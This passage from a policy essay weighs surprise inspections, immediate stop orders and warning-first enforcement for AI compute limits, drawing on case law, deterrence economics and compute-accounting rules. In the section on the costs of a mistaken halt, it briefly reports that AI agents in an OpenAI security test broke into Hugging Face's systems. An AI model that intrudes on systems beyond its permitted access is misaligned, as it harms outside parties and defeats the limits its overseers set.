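Inspections raise a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace-safety inspector arrived without notice at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a search warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him into the working area.

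By five votes to three, the Court held that the inspector needed a warrant or something equivalent. But the agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it showed that it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan. A judge could also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection could still come as a surprise.

A compute regulator could base a warrant on Shavit's plan to select chips at random. Random selection is a neutral way of choosing what to inspect, so a judge could approve it without any sign that a particular developer had cheated. The warrant should specify the buildings, chips and records that inspectors may examine. The U.S. Supreme Court considered these limits particularly important for documents, and training code and data would raise the same concern.

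Inspectors should have the warrant with them when they arrive. After the owner in Pocatello turned away its inspector, the workplace-safety agency took three months to go to court. A large site could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in much less time. The agency's 1972 manual advised inspectors to get a warrant beforehand if they expected a refusal, but a later edition dropped this advice.

Regulators can gather some evidence without a warrant. Inspectors may look at anything the public can see, which would include cooling towers visible from the road, and employees may report what they observe at work.

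The Court also recognised an exception for closely regulated industries such as alcohol and firearms, which the government had supervised for so long that anyone entering them had to expect inspections. By 2015, when it decided *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court had identified only two more, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Data centres have no comparable history. A licensing system might eventually change that, but a new regulator would be unwise to rely on the exception when a warrant is so easy to get.

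A surprise inspection can also fail because somebody warns the operator. US workplace-safety law makes it a crime to give such a warning without permission. The U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* has a provision on "giving advance notice of inspection", and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Penalties* (2019) lists the punishment as a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. The Secretary of Labor or a deputy can authorise notice when there is a good reason for it.

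A compute law could copy the offence and apply it to officials, interpreters and cloud company employees who learn of a visit in advance. The fine would have to be much higher, because a developer protecting a $100 million training run could easily pay an informant's $1,000 fine. At present, only the threat of prison would be much of a deterrent.

### The right to be heard in the EU

Under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, EU institutions must hear a person or company before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect them. The EU AI Act explicitly requires a hearing only for fines, but its Article 94 also applies a rule from the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks. Under that rule, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first, but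 must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

A regulator enforcing a compute limit would often need this exception. It resembles the American approach in the mining case, although EU law is more explicit about how long the company should normally have.

Calling a stop order an "interim measure" would not by itself remove the need for a prior hearing. In competition cases, the European Commission can order such measures to prevent serious and irreparable damage, but it must hear the company first. When it used this power against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, its order came about sixteen weeks after its formal objections. In that time, the largest data centre of December 2025 could exceed even a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

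A European regulator could argue for acting without notice by analogy with asset freezes, since a developer can quickly copy a model to another country. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that officials may freeze a terrorism suspect's money without telling him first, because he could otherwise move it. But they must give him their reasons afterwards and let him respond. The Court annulled the measure against Yassin Abdullah Kadi because the authorities had not done so.

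### Which practice is easiest to defend in court

Surprise inspections should be the easiest of the three practices for a regulator to defend in a US court. The regulator needs a warrant and a neutral plan for choosing sites, but does not have to show that anyone has exceeded the limit or that a training run is dangerous. If it inspects an operator that is within the limit, the operator loses some time and privacy but can continue training.

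Penalizing a first breach without a warning or a cure period is also defensible, provided that the developer gets a hearing before it permanently loses the money. The main difficulty is proving the breach. The regulator must have published a clear rule for counting compute, and must then show that the developer exceeded the limit under that rule. It may have to persuade a jury, since the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) restricts the fines that agencies can impose in their own proceedings, as Wright notes.

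Immediate stop orders are the hardest to defend because the developer loses something before anyone has heard its side. The regulator has to justify acting before a hearing as well as the order itself. Such an order is easiest to defend if reliable measurements show that the run will pass the limit within days, and if the order leaves the model intact and leads to a hearing within the week. If the run is still a month from the limit, the regulator should hold the hearing first.

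## The argument for acting at once

Immediate stop orders are difficult to defend in court, so their supporters have to show that acting quickly justifies the legal difficulty. They argue that a training run can finish before a warning expires, that a finished model is hard to take back, that developers will not fear punishment if a first breach goes unpunished, and that a warning gives the developer time to hide the work. These premises do not all support the same practice. Speed and irreversibility are reasons to halt a run immediately, the need for deterrence is a reason to penalise a first breach, and the risk of concealment mostly supports surprise inspections.

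### Runs that finish before the warning expires

The time a run needs to reach a limit follows from a simple division:

time to reach the limit = compute limit ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

An H100 can realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, which is about 40 per cent of its rated speed and close to what Meta achieved when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. At that speed, 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

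| Compute limit | Time with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Time with one million H100-equivalents | Chips needed to reach the limit in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes | about 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | about 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | about 100,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | about one million |

A site with a million chips is realistic, since the largest data centre of December 2025 could already do the work of about 400,000 H100s at this speed.

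Suppose a compute law had a 30-day cure period, like the one in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, and the regulator sent its warning on the day a run began. A developer with 100,000 chips could complete ten runs of 10^25 FLOP before the deadline, or one of 10^26. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, that developer would have reached only a tenth of it by the deadline, but a developer with a million chips would reach it a day early.

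If a developer with 100,000 chips were warned only after its training run had crossed a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the run could reach about eleven times the limit by the end of the cure period.

Other delays come before the warning. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. In that time, 100,000 chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP.

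A critic can reply that this is an argument only against long warnings, and that the regulator could give the developer a short one, such as six hours to respond. The regulator could also halt the run first and keep the chips idle during the cure period. Hardware might eventually make the warning's length irrelevant. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips that need a valid licence for any computation above a certain size, so that a run would stop by default when its licence expired. Until such chips exist, a run continues unless someone intervenes.

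The premise is therefore correct for any developer with at least as many chips as the last column of the table shows. That includes fairly small operators under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only the very largest sites under a limit of 10^27. This is a good reason to halt a suspected run rather than let it continue through a 30-day cure period, but not to deny the developer a chance to explain or correct a mistake during the halt.

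### A finished model is hard to take back

A factory that pollutes too much can cut its emissions later, but a forbidden model, once trained, is a file that its developer can copy. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which can be copied in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Once a copy has left the site, inspectors can't know whether they have deleted every version.

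The developer's staff also remember which data mixture worked, which settings made the training unstable and how they fixed it. That knowledge could reduce the compute needed for the next run, including a run on chips the regulator has not found.

*The FRONTIER Act* partly addresses this problem by extending emergency orders to later models trained on the restricted model's outputs. But the extension is automatic only for models developed after the government serves the order. A smaller model that the developer trained on those outputs a week earlier wouldn't be covered automatically. The Secretary could try to add that model by name, but the developer might object that it was too small to count as a frontier model. The extension also doesn't cover the engineers' know-how.

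One objection to acting at once is that a regulator can order a company to delete a model after it has been trained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. A company that wants to stay in business has good reason to obey such an order. But Everalbum had agreed to a settlement, and its models were far less valuable than a frontier model would be. A developer that had secretly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would be much more tempted to keep a copy.

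Deleting a model would work better if copies of it were useless elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that encrypt a model before it leaves them, possibly so that only certain other chips can decrypt it. A regulator that controlled the chips that can decrypt it could make a stolen copy useless. But this technology is not ready yet, and encryption would not stop the staff from using what they had learned.

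This premise largely holds despite the objection. Deletion orders are worth having, but they are a poor substitute for stopping the run. Even stopping it early does not undo everything, because the developer may have copied a half-trained model and will already have learned something from it.

Comparing the harm from a forbidden run with the cost of a mistaken halt strengthens the argument. If 100,000 H100s cost $2 an hour each, five idle days cost $24 million, and the developer can then resume from a checkpoint. If the regulator thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the run is over the limit, the expected cost of wrongly stopping a lawful run is 0.9 × $24 million, or $21.6 million. Halting the run for five days is the better choice if finishing a forbidden run would do more than $216 million of harm, since a tenth of that is $21.6 million.

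People who support a compute limit usually expect far greater harm than that. Someone who thinks a model slightly over the limit is harmless would put the figure close to zero and let the run continue. The calculation also leaves out any lead the developer loses to a competitor during the halt. It justifies stopping the run and preserving the model, but is irrelevant to whether the developer should pay a fine.

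### What a free first breach does to deterrence

The economic theory of deterrence goes back largely to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. He wrote the value a person expects from an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment expressed in money. The utility function U measures how much the person values a given sum. Raising either p or f lowers the expected value, so fewer people should find the offence worthwhile.

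Becker's offender keeps the income from the offence even if convicted. A developer that the regulator stops halfway through a run never gets the finished model, so the formula needs a small change. Let G be the gain from finishing the run, p the chance of being stopped, c the cost the developer then loses, and F the penalty. If there is no warning stage, the law deters the breach when:

p(F + c) > (1 − p)G

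The left side is what the developer can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Now suppose the law includes a warning stage, and a developer that stops when warned pays nothing. The penalty drops out of the calculation:

pc > (1 − p)G

Legislators could then raise F to any level without affecting a developer's first attempt.

Suppose that finishing the run is worth $5 billion to the developer (G), that being stopped would waste $0.5 billion (c), and that the chance of being stopped is 50 per cent. The wasted amount is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, and the other two figures are invented. Without a warning stage, any penalty above $4.5 billion deters the breach. If the first breach brings only a warning, the developer gains $2.5 billion on average and loses $0.25 billion. The run would then be worthwhile unless the chance of being stopped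 exceeded G/(G + c), or 91 per cent.

| Chance of being stopped | Penalty needed if there is no warning stage | Effect of a free first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $44.5 billion | no deterrence |
| 25% | $14.5 billion | no deterrence |
| 50% | $4.5 billion | no deterrence |
| 75% | $1.2 billion | no deterrence |
| 90% | $56 million | no deterrence |
| 95% | none | the lost cost deters the breach |

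The chance of being stopped deters a developer more than the size of the penalty does. Becker reported that people with judicial experience generally believed this about crime, though he found that none of the prominent theories explained it. In his formula, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds equally to a 10 per cent increase in the chance or the penalty. In the example with a $4.5 billion penalty, however, raising the chance of being stopped by a tenth, from 50 to 55 per cent, costs the developer $500 million on average, while raising the penalty by a tenth costs it $225 million. The chance has the larger effect because a developer that is stopped loses its gain and also pays the penalty.

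These results assume that the developer knows the odds, treats a 50 per cent chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2.5 billion, and can pay the penalty. A fine above $2 billion would deter a company with only $2 billion to lose no more than a $2 billion fine would, so the chance of stopping it would have to exceed 67 per cent. Whether real companies respond to penalties in this way is an empirical question.

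The formula also assumes that any developer who finishes a run escapes the penalty. If audits later caught half of all finished runs, and developers kept the gain but paid the penalty, a penalty above $3 billion would be enough to deter them. The regulator can count on audits to deter developers in this way only if crossing the limit is itself an offence.

The formula leaves out penalties imposed on the innocent, which weaken deterrence because a developer may be penalized even if it obeys the law. The economist George Stigler makes this point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), a reply to Becker that first appeared in 1970. If the regulator wrongly imposed the same penalty on one in ten compliant developers, the penalty needed in the example would rise from $4.5 billion to about $5.6 billion. A regulator that wants to act at once therefore has particular reason to measure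 compute accurately.

Supporters of a warning stage can object that a first breach would still have consequences, since the law could make the developer surrender the model and suspend all its training for a year. In the example, however, these measures would deter the developer only if they cost it more than $5 billion. A regulator that imposed them would in effect be applying a heavy penalty for a first breach.

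Stigler offers a better reason for leniency. A first-time offender may have broken the law almost by accident and may be very unlikely to do it again, so a heavy punishment achieves little. This reasoning fits a developer that forgot to count the compute it used for reinforcement learning. But a developer that breaks the limit deliberately may only need to do so once to get the model it wants. It could also set up a new company for each attempt and escape punishment each time as a first-time offender, unless the law treated affiliated companies as one developer.

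How much this matters depends on how much harm a violation would do. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker looked for the amount of crime at which the total loss to society is lowest, rather than trying to eliminate crime, because enforcement is expensive too. A government could tolerate a few developers exploiting the warning stage if a run slightly over the limit did little harm, but not if a single run could be catastrophic, as supporters of a limit fear.

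The premise that a warning weakens deterrence is convincing for deliberate breaches if "warning" means a promise not to punish a developer that stops. An early alert or a letter demanding an explanation does not weaken deterrence in this way if the developer is still punished for the breach.

### Time to hide the work

A warning also gives a determined developer time to delete its logs, relabel training as inference or send a checkpoint to another site. A checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger than the finished model, but a fast connection could still transfer it in an hour or two.

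If a warning allowed some developers to escape, it would weaken deterrence even under a law that still penalised a first breach. In the earlier example, suppose that three in ten of the developers the regulator would have stopped hid the run and finished it. The chance of being stopped would fall from 50 to 35 per cent, and the penalty needed to deter a breach would rise from $4.5 billion to about $8.8 billion.

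Moving the chips is much harder than moving a file. A group of 100,000 H100s uses around 100 megawatts, and the developer would need another building with that much power and cooling. If the chips were registered and metered, the regulator would see the power use fall and could search for the missing hardware. Petrie and colleagues also suggest chips that work only if they can confirm they are near trusted landmarks.

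Petrie and colleagues also propose that a chip stop working if its owner fails to install a regular software update, for example every three months. Without the location check, someone who took 10,000 chips away immediately after an update could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped working. The proposal would allow the authorities to shorten the interval, and they would need to do so under a low compute limit.

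Chips do seem to reach places where governments do not want them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. If true, this would show that export controls can fail after a sale, but it would be weak evidence about a site where inspectors already count the chips and read the meters.

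The objection is mostly right for monitored hardware, particularly under high limits. A developer needs about a million chips to reach 10^27 FLOP in a month, and could hardly move them unnoticed. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month takes only about 1,000 chips, which would fit into ten shipping containers.

The premise that a warning gives a developer time to hide or destroy evidence is stronger for data and for undeclared sites. At a monitored site, the regulator can reduce this danger by ordering the developer to preserve its records. At an undeclared site, the regulator has no meters or list of chips to rely on, so it should wait until inspectors are inside before asking for an explanation.

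### How much a breach should cost

Removing the warning stage achieves little if the penalty is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, the maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $10 million a day, less than 6 per cent of that revenue.

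The fine is better compared with the gain from finishing the run than with revenue, since revenue is not profit and one new model would bring in only part of it. A developer with 100,000 chips that ignored an order and carried out a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 29 days and could owe $290 million. A developer with a million chips would need three days and could owe $30 million. If the model is worth $5 billion, neither fine is much of a deterrent. A daily fine also favours the developer with the most chips, because that developer finishes sooner.

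The $10 million maximum applies to each violation, so affiliated companies that also disobeyed could owe separate fines. The bill's prison terms would probably worry executives more than a fine their company could afford. The amounts may also change. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a revised summary on 19 November. The matching bill text had not appeared a week later.

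Stigler's best-known objection to imposing the heaviest possible penalty for any breach is that it gives an offender no reason to stop at a small offence. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Such a penalty lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra punishment that discourages someone from making an offence worse. A legislator might favour it because raising a fine costs much less than hiring inspectors.

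Suppose the law dissolves a company for any breach of a 10^25 FLOP compute limit, and a developer discovers that it has used 1.04 × 10^25 because of a counting mistake. Going on to 10^26 would bring no heavier punishment, so the developer might gamble on finishing the model. It would also have little reason to report the mistake.

Under a flat penalty, a developer still has one reason to stop, because a longer run gives the regulator more time to discover it. Stigler also expects the state to pursue serious offences more persistently. But for a developer with a very large cluster, the extra time may be only a few days.

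Stigler also shows why the regulator should try harder to catch large runs. If the chance of detection is p for each offence, the chance of being caught at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer that carried out five forbidden runs with a 20 per cent risk each would have a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once. It would be safer for the developer to carry out a single run five times as large if that also carried a risk of only 20 per cent, even though the larger run might be worse for everybody else.

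His solution is to make the expected penalty rise with the expected gain. Suppose every additional 10^25 FLOP makes the model worth another $500 million to the developer. If the chance of being stopped is 50 per cent, the penalty must rise by about $500 million for each additional 10^25 FLOP. If the chance is 25 per cent, it must rise by about $1.5 billion. Charging by the amount of compute also removes the advantage that a daily fine gives fast clusters.

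In both emergency-powers bills, the maximum daily fine for defying an emergency order is at least ten times the maximum for lesser violations. A company that has failed to file a report therefore still has a reason to obey an order. But neither bill bases the fine on the amount of compute, so a law that set a compute limit would need its own scale of fines.

Such a scale makes it easier to penalise a first breach without a warning, because a small mistake no longer leads to a ruinous fine. At $500 million for each 10^25 FLOP above a limit of 10^25, the developer that was four per cent over would owe $20 million even if it stopped at once, and $4.5 billion if it continued to 10^26.

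## The argument for warning first

Whether a developer is four per cent over a limit depends on what the regulator counts. Supporters of a warning stage therefore argue first that a regulator that gives no warning may act against a developer that has done nothing wrong. They also argue that warnings keep developers cooperative, reduce the workload of a small inspectorate, encourage companies to admit mistakes and prevent expensive halts to training.

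### One project, three totals

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers also use a lot of compute outside that run. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* lists experiments at various scales, models that developers never release, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

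The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, says providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes experiments that contribute only through what staff learn from them. It also excludes the training of the "teacher" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate the teacher's outputs.

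*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends also counting the teacher and the discarded versions, because developers could otherwise shift their computing into whatever the rule exempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends excluding discarded versions in its *Issue Brief*.

The table applies three of these rules to an invented project under a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

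| Part of the project | Compute used (FLOP) | Final pretraining run only | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.0 × 10^24 | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^24 | – | counts | counts |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 | – | counts | counts |
| Teacher model | 4.0 × 10^24 | – | – | counts |
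| Failed run, discarded | 2.0 × 10^24 | – | – | counts |
| **Total** | | 7.0 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.55 × 10^25 |
| **Result** | | legal | legal | illegal |

Small choices can change the result under a single rule too. If this developer had kept five of every 100 synthetic samples instead of ten, it would have had to generate twice as many to get the same amount of training data. The Commission's total would then be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

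Casper and colleagues' rule is sometimes more lenient than the Commission's. It would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. The Commission counts all compute that directly changes the model's parameters. A developer that used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model and 2 × 10^23 FLOP to teach it to refuse such requests would be within the limit under Casper and colleagues' rule but one per cent over it under the Commission's.

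Fine-tuning an existing model raises a similar problem. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1 with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would fall well below that threshold. But Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate their treaty, and the same fine-tuning would use five times that amount.

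Under the draft treaty, failed trials could also count toward the limit of 10^24 FLOP. The draft defines a training run to include large searches for the best training settings, in which a developer trains many trial versions of a model. A trial of 6 × 10^21 FLOP would be too small to need reporting on its own, but if officials added 200 of them together, the total would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit.

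A regulator can't avoid these disputes by choosing the narrowest count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If the teacher's compute didn't count, a company could distil a powerful model that predates the limit into a new one, and very little compute would count towards the limit.

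The best reply is that legislators can settle most of this beforehand. The Commission's list shows that officials can write fairly detailed counting rules. Casper and colleagues would also require an itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, so that a dispute would concern particular items rather than the whole total. For doubtful items, the regulator could offer advance rulings, as many tax authorities do. The developer would describe its plan, and the regulator would state in writing what will count. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that a technical body approve, before training begins, a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run.

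Advance rulings would have saved the developer in the table from finding out about its teacher model too late. They work less well for new techniques. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developers had models generate whole practice environments, including tasks and marking schemes. Current counting rules do not clearly cover that work. Another problem is that the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. That is tolerable for a reporting threshold, but a compute limit needs a rule on which figure determines whether the developer broke it.

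Clear rules therefore remove the need for a warning on any question a developer could have asked in advance. Where the rules didn't cover a question, the developer should have a chance to explain how it counted its compute before it pays a fine, which is a much narrower protection than excusing every developer's first breach.

### Cooperation needs a next time

Much of the academic case for warning first comes from responsive regulation, a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes it as arguably the most influential recent model of how to enforce regulations. The regulator has a pyramid of measures, starts at the bottom with persuasion, and moves up only if the company refuses to cooperate, using coercion as a last resort. For a compute limit, the steps might be a phone call, a formal warning, a fine, a suspension of all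 large runs and finally the loss of the company's chips.

Ayres and Braithwaite gave two reasons for starting gently. The first applies to companies that care only about money. If the regulator is lenient while a company obeys, punishes it when it cheats and forgives it when it obeys again, the company does best by obeying, as long as the two expect to keep dealing with each other. Game theorists call the regulator's strategy tit for tat.

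The second reason is that many managers obey the law because it is the law, or because they take pride in their work. Braithwaite, who studied nursing-home inspections, reported that profit-making homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers like these resent a regulator that treats them as suspects, and may start looking for loopholes. But Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies that cared only about money to exploit a regulator that relied on persuasion alone. They thought a regulator could safely use persuasion only if it also had severe penalties in reserve.

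The theory fits AI companies in some respects. Only a handful of them train the largest models, so a regulator would deal with each one often. It would also need their help. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that regulators lack the companies' expertise and information and can get both only by collaborating with them, although it also calls for close oversight. The European Commission has chosen a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages providers to stay in informal contact with its AI Office during training.

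Tit for tat works because a company that cheats today loses more later, but a single over-limit run may be the only dealing that matters. A factory that saves $50,000 by leaving a guard off a machine is worse off within two years if stricter inspections then cost it $30,000 a year. But if a developer gains $5 billion from a forbidden model, stricter treatment costing $300 million a year would take almost 17 years to cancel the gain. A company set up for a single run would not be around to be treated strictly. And if the model caused the kind of catastrophe that supporters of a limit fear, no later punishment would make up for it.

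Field tests could establish whether escalation improves compliance with ordinary rules, but even good results would not remove this difficulty. A regulator can reasonably be patient about a late report or a badly installed meter, because it will deal with the same developer again and nobody gains a forbidden model from such violations. It has much less reason to be patient once a training run has passed the limit.

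### Stretching a small inspectorate

Penalties also take up staff time, because the company may contest a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite remarked that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. The economist Winston Harrington showed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) how a regulator might need very few fines. He wanted to explain why American companies seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were rare and the authorities seldom fined violators they found.

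In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts companies into two groups by their past behaviour. It inspects the ordinary group rarely and treats violations there leniently, but moves violators to a strict group with more inspections and real fines. A company can return to the ordinary group by obeying.

An invented example shows why this helps. Obeying a rule costs a company $100,000 a month, and the maximum fine is $200,000. If inspectors visit a third of all companies each month, a violator pays about $67,000 a month on average, so breaking the rule is cheaper. The regulator then divides the companies as follows:

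- In the ordinary group, inspectors visit 20 per cent of companies a month. A violator pays nothing but moves to the strict group.
- In the strict group, they visit 40 per cent a month and impose the full fine. A company they find obeying has a one in four chance of returning to the ordinary group.

A company that kept breaking the rule in the strict group would pay $80,000 a month on average and never leave the group. If it obeys there, it pays $100,000 a month but leaves after ten months on average. It then spends about five months in the ordinary group, breaking the rule at no cost, until inspectors catch it again. Over the whole cycle it pays about $67,000 a month, so obeying in the strict group costs less. The company now obeys two thirds of the time, whereas before it never obeyed. The regulator makes no more visits than before and never collects a fine.

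Those five free months are the problem for a compute limit, because a developer with 10,000 H100s needs only about one month to reach 10^25 FLOP. It could finish a forbidden model before its first transfer to the strict group. Obeying two thirds of the time may be a large improvement under a pollution rule, where each month of clean operation does some good, but a developer that has already trained the model it wanted gives up little by obeying afterwards.

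The regulator can still use the two groups to enforce lesser duties. It could move a developer to the strict group for registering chips late, leaving gaps in its training records or letting a meter fail, and then inspect that developer more often. Exceeding the compute limit would bring a penalty in either group. Grouping developers this way would be useful under a low limit, since Shavit's method would need more than 2,000 inspectors worldwide to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

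### Rewarding developers that come forward

A company usually discovers its own counting mistakes before an inspector does. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), worked out how a government can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. An offender that stays silent expects to pay the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. One that reports itself should pay slightly less than that:

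fine after self-reporting < chance of detection × full fine

Suppose a developer is 4 per cent over a limit of 10^25 FLOP and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught and fined $20 million. Staying silent costs it $5 million on average, so it will report itself if doing so cuts the fine to $4.9 million. The expected cost of a breach barely changes for developers deciding how carefully to count their compute. The regulator saves the cost of finding the breach and learns about the model while there may still be only one copy.

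A general warning with a cure period, by contrast, would undermine self-reporting. The lower fine is for developers that come forward before the regulator knows about the breach, whereas a warning goes to a developer the regulator has already caught. If every developer that is caught can escape punishment by correcting the breach, none has a reason to come forward and pay $4.9 million. For the same reason, the lower fine should no longer be available once the regulator has sent an alert or inspectors have arrived.

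Kaplow and Shavell's result needs some adjustment for AI models. In their analysis, offenders keep what they gained from the offence, but a developer that reports an over-limit run would have to give up at least part of its gain. Suppose it has to return to a checkpoint from before the limit, at a cost of $1 million. Reporting then costs $1 million plus the reduced fine, while silence has an expected cost of a quarter of $21 million, or $5.25 million. The reduced fine must therefore be below $4.25 million for reporting to cost less.

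Self-reporting's main weakness is that it does little about deliberate breaches. If reporting meant surrendering a model worth $5 billion, the developer would stay silent even if it faced no fine. Self-reporting also depends on inspections. If the chance of detection were only one per cent, the reduced fine would have to be below $200,000 to make reporting worthwhile, even ignoring the cost of returning to the checkpoint. The argument is persuasive for honest mistakes, but it supports a discount for developers who report them and the full penalty for those who wait to be caught.

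### What a mistaken halt costs

If a regulator halts a training run by mistake, it cannot give back the lost time the way it could repay a fine with interest. A halt leaves chips idle, gives competitors a chance to catch up, and may delay other projects waiting to use the same cluster. Supporters of a warning argue that sending a letter first would avoid these harms if the run turned out to be legal.

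One reply is that a halt can be reversed, as OpenAI showed in August 2026. Agents in one of its security tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI suspected that its forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

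The hold affected a run for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI still released Astra itself on 3 September. Axios reported that the company described Astra as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The pause was still expensive. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but this is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. At $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for the ten days between the announcement and the restart would have cost $48 million. The true cost could be higher, because newer chips are more expensive and the pause began before the announcement,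 or lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work.

OpenAI also had advantages that a developer under a stop order would lack. It chose when to stop, knew what it wanted to fix and decided when to start again. A regulator might take much longer to be satisfied. The example is good evidence that a developer can resume a very large run after a hold, but the harm from a mistaken order would depend mostly on how quickly officials corrected it.

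### An early alert, then a stop order without a verdict

Many of the arguments for and against warning first apply to different stages of enforcement, so a law can accommodate several of them. It can give the developer an alert before a training run reaches the limit, let the regulator stop the run immediately if the alert does not resolve the problem, and leave guilt to be decided later.

The alert must come early enough to allow for both the speed of the run and errors in the count. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^24 FLOP in three days. If the developer needs three days to answer an alert, the alert must come before the true total reaches about 9 × 10^24. If the reported total may also be up to 30 per cent too low, the alert must come when the reported total is 6.9 × 10^24. A more accurate count would let the developer get much closer to the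 limit before anyone contacted it.

The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission would be too long for this purpose. In that time, the same 10,000 chips could add 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost half the limit.

If the run is about to pass the limit or already has, the regulator can still allow a very short time for an explanation. OpenAI has a comparable rule for its own staff. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, 100,000 H100s perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 7 per cent of a limit of 10^24 and less than one per cent of a limit of 10^25. Half an hour is enough to point out an obvious mistake, such as a meter connected to the wrong building, but not to settle a dispute about synthetic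 data.

A regulator can order a stop without accusing anyone. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body could pause even an approved run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, and the run could continue once the body considered it safe. A stop order under a compute limit could likewise mean only that the regulator has serious doubts about the total compute used.

The developer in the table might go through the procedure like this:

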